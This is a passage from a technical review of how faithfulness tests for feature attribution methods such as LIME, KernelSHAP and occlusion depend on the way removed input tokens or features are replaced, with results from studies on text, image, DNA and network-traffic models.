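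Their own objection is that the drop doesn't mean what readers expect when the inputs are unlike the model's training data. People expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from that data. On unfamiliar inputs, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random seed that set the model's starting weights, and the model prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and training settings.

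One example is a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Occlusion scores a word by subtracting the model's output for a mask token, which never appeared in training, from its output for the word. Suppose two models trained with different random seeds both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, "superb" scores 0.45 with the first model and 0.05 with the second, though both learned the same thing about the word.

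The argument applies to explanations as well as tests. It applies more to LIME and KernelSHAP than to occlusion, because those two methods remove many units at once.

Hase and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose under five rules for replacing removed tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds on SNLI and on film-review sentences, then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of tokens, using the same selection for every rule. They took higher accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were more like the training data.

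| Replacement rule | What happens to a removed token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The model ignores its position | One of the two best rules |
| Mask token | A special token takes its place | One of the two best rules |
| Deletion | The text becomes shorter | 4.7 points below the best rule for RoBERTa on film reviews |
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes all zeros | Up to 10.5 points below the best rule for BERT on film reviews |
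| Resampling | The output is an average over likely replacement words | Often more than 10 points below the best rule |

Resampling gave the lowest accuracy, even though it is meant to produce natural text. The cause could be misleading replacements rather than strange inputs. If "dull" replaces "superb", the sentence is still ordinary, but its correct label may have changed. Accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how natural the inputs are.

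Hase and colleagues removed almost all the differences between the rules they tried for removing tokens by training the models on altered inputs. They added a copy of every training example with 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens missing. This raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average.

The training also changed the results of the faithfulness tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, random search scored 55.8 for comprehensiveness on ordinary models and 31.6 on the specially trained ones. LIME fell less, from 52.0 to 36.3, and so overtook random search. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, but the size of the drop shows how much of a good score can come from a model's reactions to strange text. Hase and colleagues suggest that on such text it is easier to find sets of tokens that push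 the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

### Objections to the remedies

Retraining includes altered inputs in the training data, but the test then evaluates a new model, which may not behave like the one in use. Retraining also takes a lot of computation and evaluates many explanations together, so it cannot check a single one. EVAL-X, another remedy, trains a separate model on altered inputs and uses it only for evaluation. Hase and colleagues object that this model may not behave like the one that made the predictions.

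Madsen and colleagues train on masked text from the start, so they don't need a second model. Their statistical check uses the model's internal activations, and masked texts passed it consistently only after fine-tuning on masked text. With ordinary fine-tuning, a model given only mask tokens did worse than always guessing the most common class. Passing the check doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, because it means only that the test found no difference.

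This remedy works only for someone who controls the training. An auditor who fine-tunes a finished model this way is again testing a different model, and a customer of a closed model cannot fine-tune it. The remedy may also worsen the overlap between test and method. Madsen and colleagues say the strong results of occlusion and beam search are expected, because both methods use the masking that the model has learned to handle. They do not compare against ordinarily fine-tuned models, because they consider the test invalid for those models.

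Filling gaps with words from a language model or from other examples needs no training, but the new words also influence the prediction. The test therefore measures whether the original words have more influence than their replacements, as well as whether the model relied on the original words. Averaging over many replacements reduces this problem but multiplies the number of model calls.

### Two ways of altering the same text

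Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how far the choice between deletion and filling can change a result. They kept the highest-scored 20 per cent of tokens, then either deleted the rest or replaced them with text from other examples, leaving out words that give away the label. They calculated how much of the prediction survived:

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

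Here $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction and $x$ is the full text. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive, 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 when the text is empty. The two words preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, or 79 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so a win rate of about 50 per cent is no better than chance.

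They tested seven language models with attention weights and gradients as scores. The table shows some of the win rates, in per cent:

| Model and data | Scores | Deletion | Text from other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1, e-SNLI | Gradient | 97.2 | 90.1 |
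| Qwen, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention scores fell by 44 points to below chance. Attention scored slightly higher than gradients with deletion but 41 points lower with borrowed text. An evaluator who used only one rule would have been confident in a ranking that the other rule reverses. Gaps this large are rare. For attention scores on the three datasets of short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points.

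Basu and Chakraborty argue that comparing an explanation with random tokens under the same alteration cancels the effects of strange inputs. The 44-point gap suggests that some of those effects remain. Borrowed text also changes the task. In e-SNLI, it can alter the relationship between the two sentences, so a low win rate may mean that the replacements were misleading. They advise reporting both results and treating a large gap as uncertainty about the testing method.

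With deletion, the win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of 56 English results, 14 of them for gradient scores. Six of the 18 were above 47 per cent, which is too close to chance to show that the explanations were misleading. Basu and Chakraborty did not test LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. In Delaunay's comparison on short texts, all three did far better than a random order.

How the input is altered affects rankings outside text too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) studied breast scans and found that which of the two best methods ranked first on the deletion test depended on the replacement rule. *Position* (2026) compared methods on models that read DNA sequences. Integrated gradients did best on deletion for most of the proteins studied, while LIME and in-silico mutagenesis restored the model's confidence fastest on insertion. In-silico mutagenesis works much like occlusion,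 changing one position at a time. For two proteins chosen as hard cases, every method did badly on deletion.

### Soft removal

Zhao and Shan used a softened sufficiency test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is meant to avoid badly damaged inputs.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the expected number of tokens kept is then the sum of the scores. A method that assigns higher average scores keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original. Doubling every score, if all stayed below 1, would improve the result without changing how the words rank.

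Huang and Chan measured this on long film reviews with Llama 3.1. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal representation at a time, kept 8 words on average and scored 0.032 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and reached 0.132, the second-best result of eight, behind Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words and reached 0.138. Random scores ranked in the middle on soft comprehensiveness.

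They correct the bias by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the target share. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 25 per cent of the tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 40 per cent and leave the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and report the area under the curve.

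With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both models tested. They still beat three of the eight real methods on comprehensiveness with Llama, so keeping equal amounts of text fixes only part of the problem. ReAGent had the second-worst average sufficiency on both models. Huang and Chan ran it with a limited number of steps to save computation, which may partly explain the low ranking. Even so, Zhao and Shan's finding that ReAGent is more faithful than LIME is unreliable until someone repeats the comparison with equal amounts of text.

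Huang and Chan did not test LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion. All three can give negative scores, which an evaluator would first have to rescale to between 0 and 1. In the uncorrected test, that rescaling would determine how many words each method keeps.

### Network records that break the rules

Strange inputs are easier to spot in tables whose columns follow strict rules. In a record of network traffic, the largest packet cannot be smaller than the average packet, and a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags. LIME and KernelSHAP change column values without checking such rules, so they can run the model on records that could never occur.

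El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* that if an explainer uses only valid records, two models that agree on all valid records must receive the same explanation. If it also uses impossible records, the explanations can differ even though the models would behave identically on any real traffic. The same is true of faithfulness tests.

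They built a version of LIME that draws a protocol from the training data, draws the matching categories, adds noise to the numerical columns and then repairs any broken rules. The matching version of SHAP uses normal traffic as its background data, and repairs the altered records when it runs KernelSHAP. They compared both with the standard versions on four datasets and three kinds of classifier. Their test replaces the highest-scored columns with average values and correlates the size of the scores with the drop in the model's output. The table gives averages over the four datasets:

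| Classifier | SHAP, standard | SHAP, with rules | LIME, standard | LIME, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| XGBoost | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

LIME's correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, including all four with the neural network. Four changed from positive to negative, the largest from 0.49 to −0.30, and one changed from −0.05 to 0.20. An evaluator could therefore judge LIME moderately faithful or misleading on the same model, depending on how LIME generated its altered records.

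The experiment does not show which version of LIME is better. It changed the sampling and the repair together, so either could have caused the difference. The test also replaces columns with averages, which can create records that break the same rules. A method that learns only from valid records may then score poorly because the test uses impossible ones.

Repeating LIME's explanations gave mixed results too. In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME chose the same top columns on every run, while the version with rules had an average overlap of 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues present this lower overlap as variability that standard LIME had hidden. But the version with rules was more repeatable in all six of the other combinations. The researchers do not report the random seeds, and reusing a seed could produce perfect repeatability by itself.

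SHAP had a higher average correlation than LIME for every classifier, with and without the rules. But the study used "SHAP" for several algorithms, and only KernelSHAP repairs the altered records. On XGBoost, an explanation took 0.1 milliseconds without the rules and about two seconds with them, so the algorithm or its settings probably changed too. The study did not include occlusion.

### Can the tests recognise random scores?

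A useful test should at least rate a real explanation better than random numbers. Chan and colleagues checked this with 8,000 pairs of explanations for each combination of three text datasets and two models. One explanation in each pair came from LIME, occlusion or a gradient method, and the other was random. On average, comprehensiveness rated the real explanation better in about 76 per cent of pairs and sufficiency in about 74 per cent, the two best results. A test that counts only whether removing the top word flips the decision rated the real explanation better in about 9 per cent, mostly because removing either explanation's top word did not flip it.

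Some of the failures may be due to faulty explanations. Chan and colleagues assume that a real method is very likely to beat random scores, but Basu and Chakraborty found gradient scores that did not. Whatever the cause, a result for a single text is weak evidence. On one film-review sentence, LIME ranked best of four methods by the share of words it had to remove to flip the decision and worst by sufficiency, while occlusion ranked worst by the first measure and best by the second. Averaging over hundreds of texts reduces random errors of this kind but does not correct a bias that affects every text.

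### Comparisons that survive

KernelSHAP's advantage over occlusion on interchangeable evidence is the best-supported difference between the three methods. The mathematics predicts it, and the share of Delaunay's planted code words among each method's top words confirms it without a removal test.

On ordinary short texts, KernelSHAP had better sufficiency than occlusion whether Delaunay deleted words or masked them. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to one replacement rule, although most of the models had not been trained with the mask token. LIME's rank is less certain, because whether it did better or worse than each of the other two methods sometimes depended on the rule.

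Several of occlusion's best results are weak evidence that it is faithful, because the tests on voltage signals and the correlation test on tables altered the input in much the same way as occlusion does. On images, the three methods rank differently in two large comparisons, and a different rule for replacing the removed parts could change the ranking again.

For tabular data on network traffic, SHAP still did better than LIME after the switch to valid records. It might not do better on a different test, since LIME did as well or better in the tests by Spieker and colleagues.

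In tests by Hase and colleagues, LIME outperformed integrated gradients whether or not the model was trained on altered text, so unfamiliar inputs alone do not explain the difference. None of these studies included this check for LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion together.
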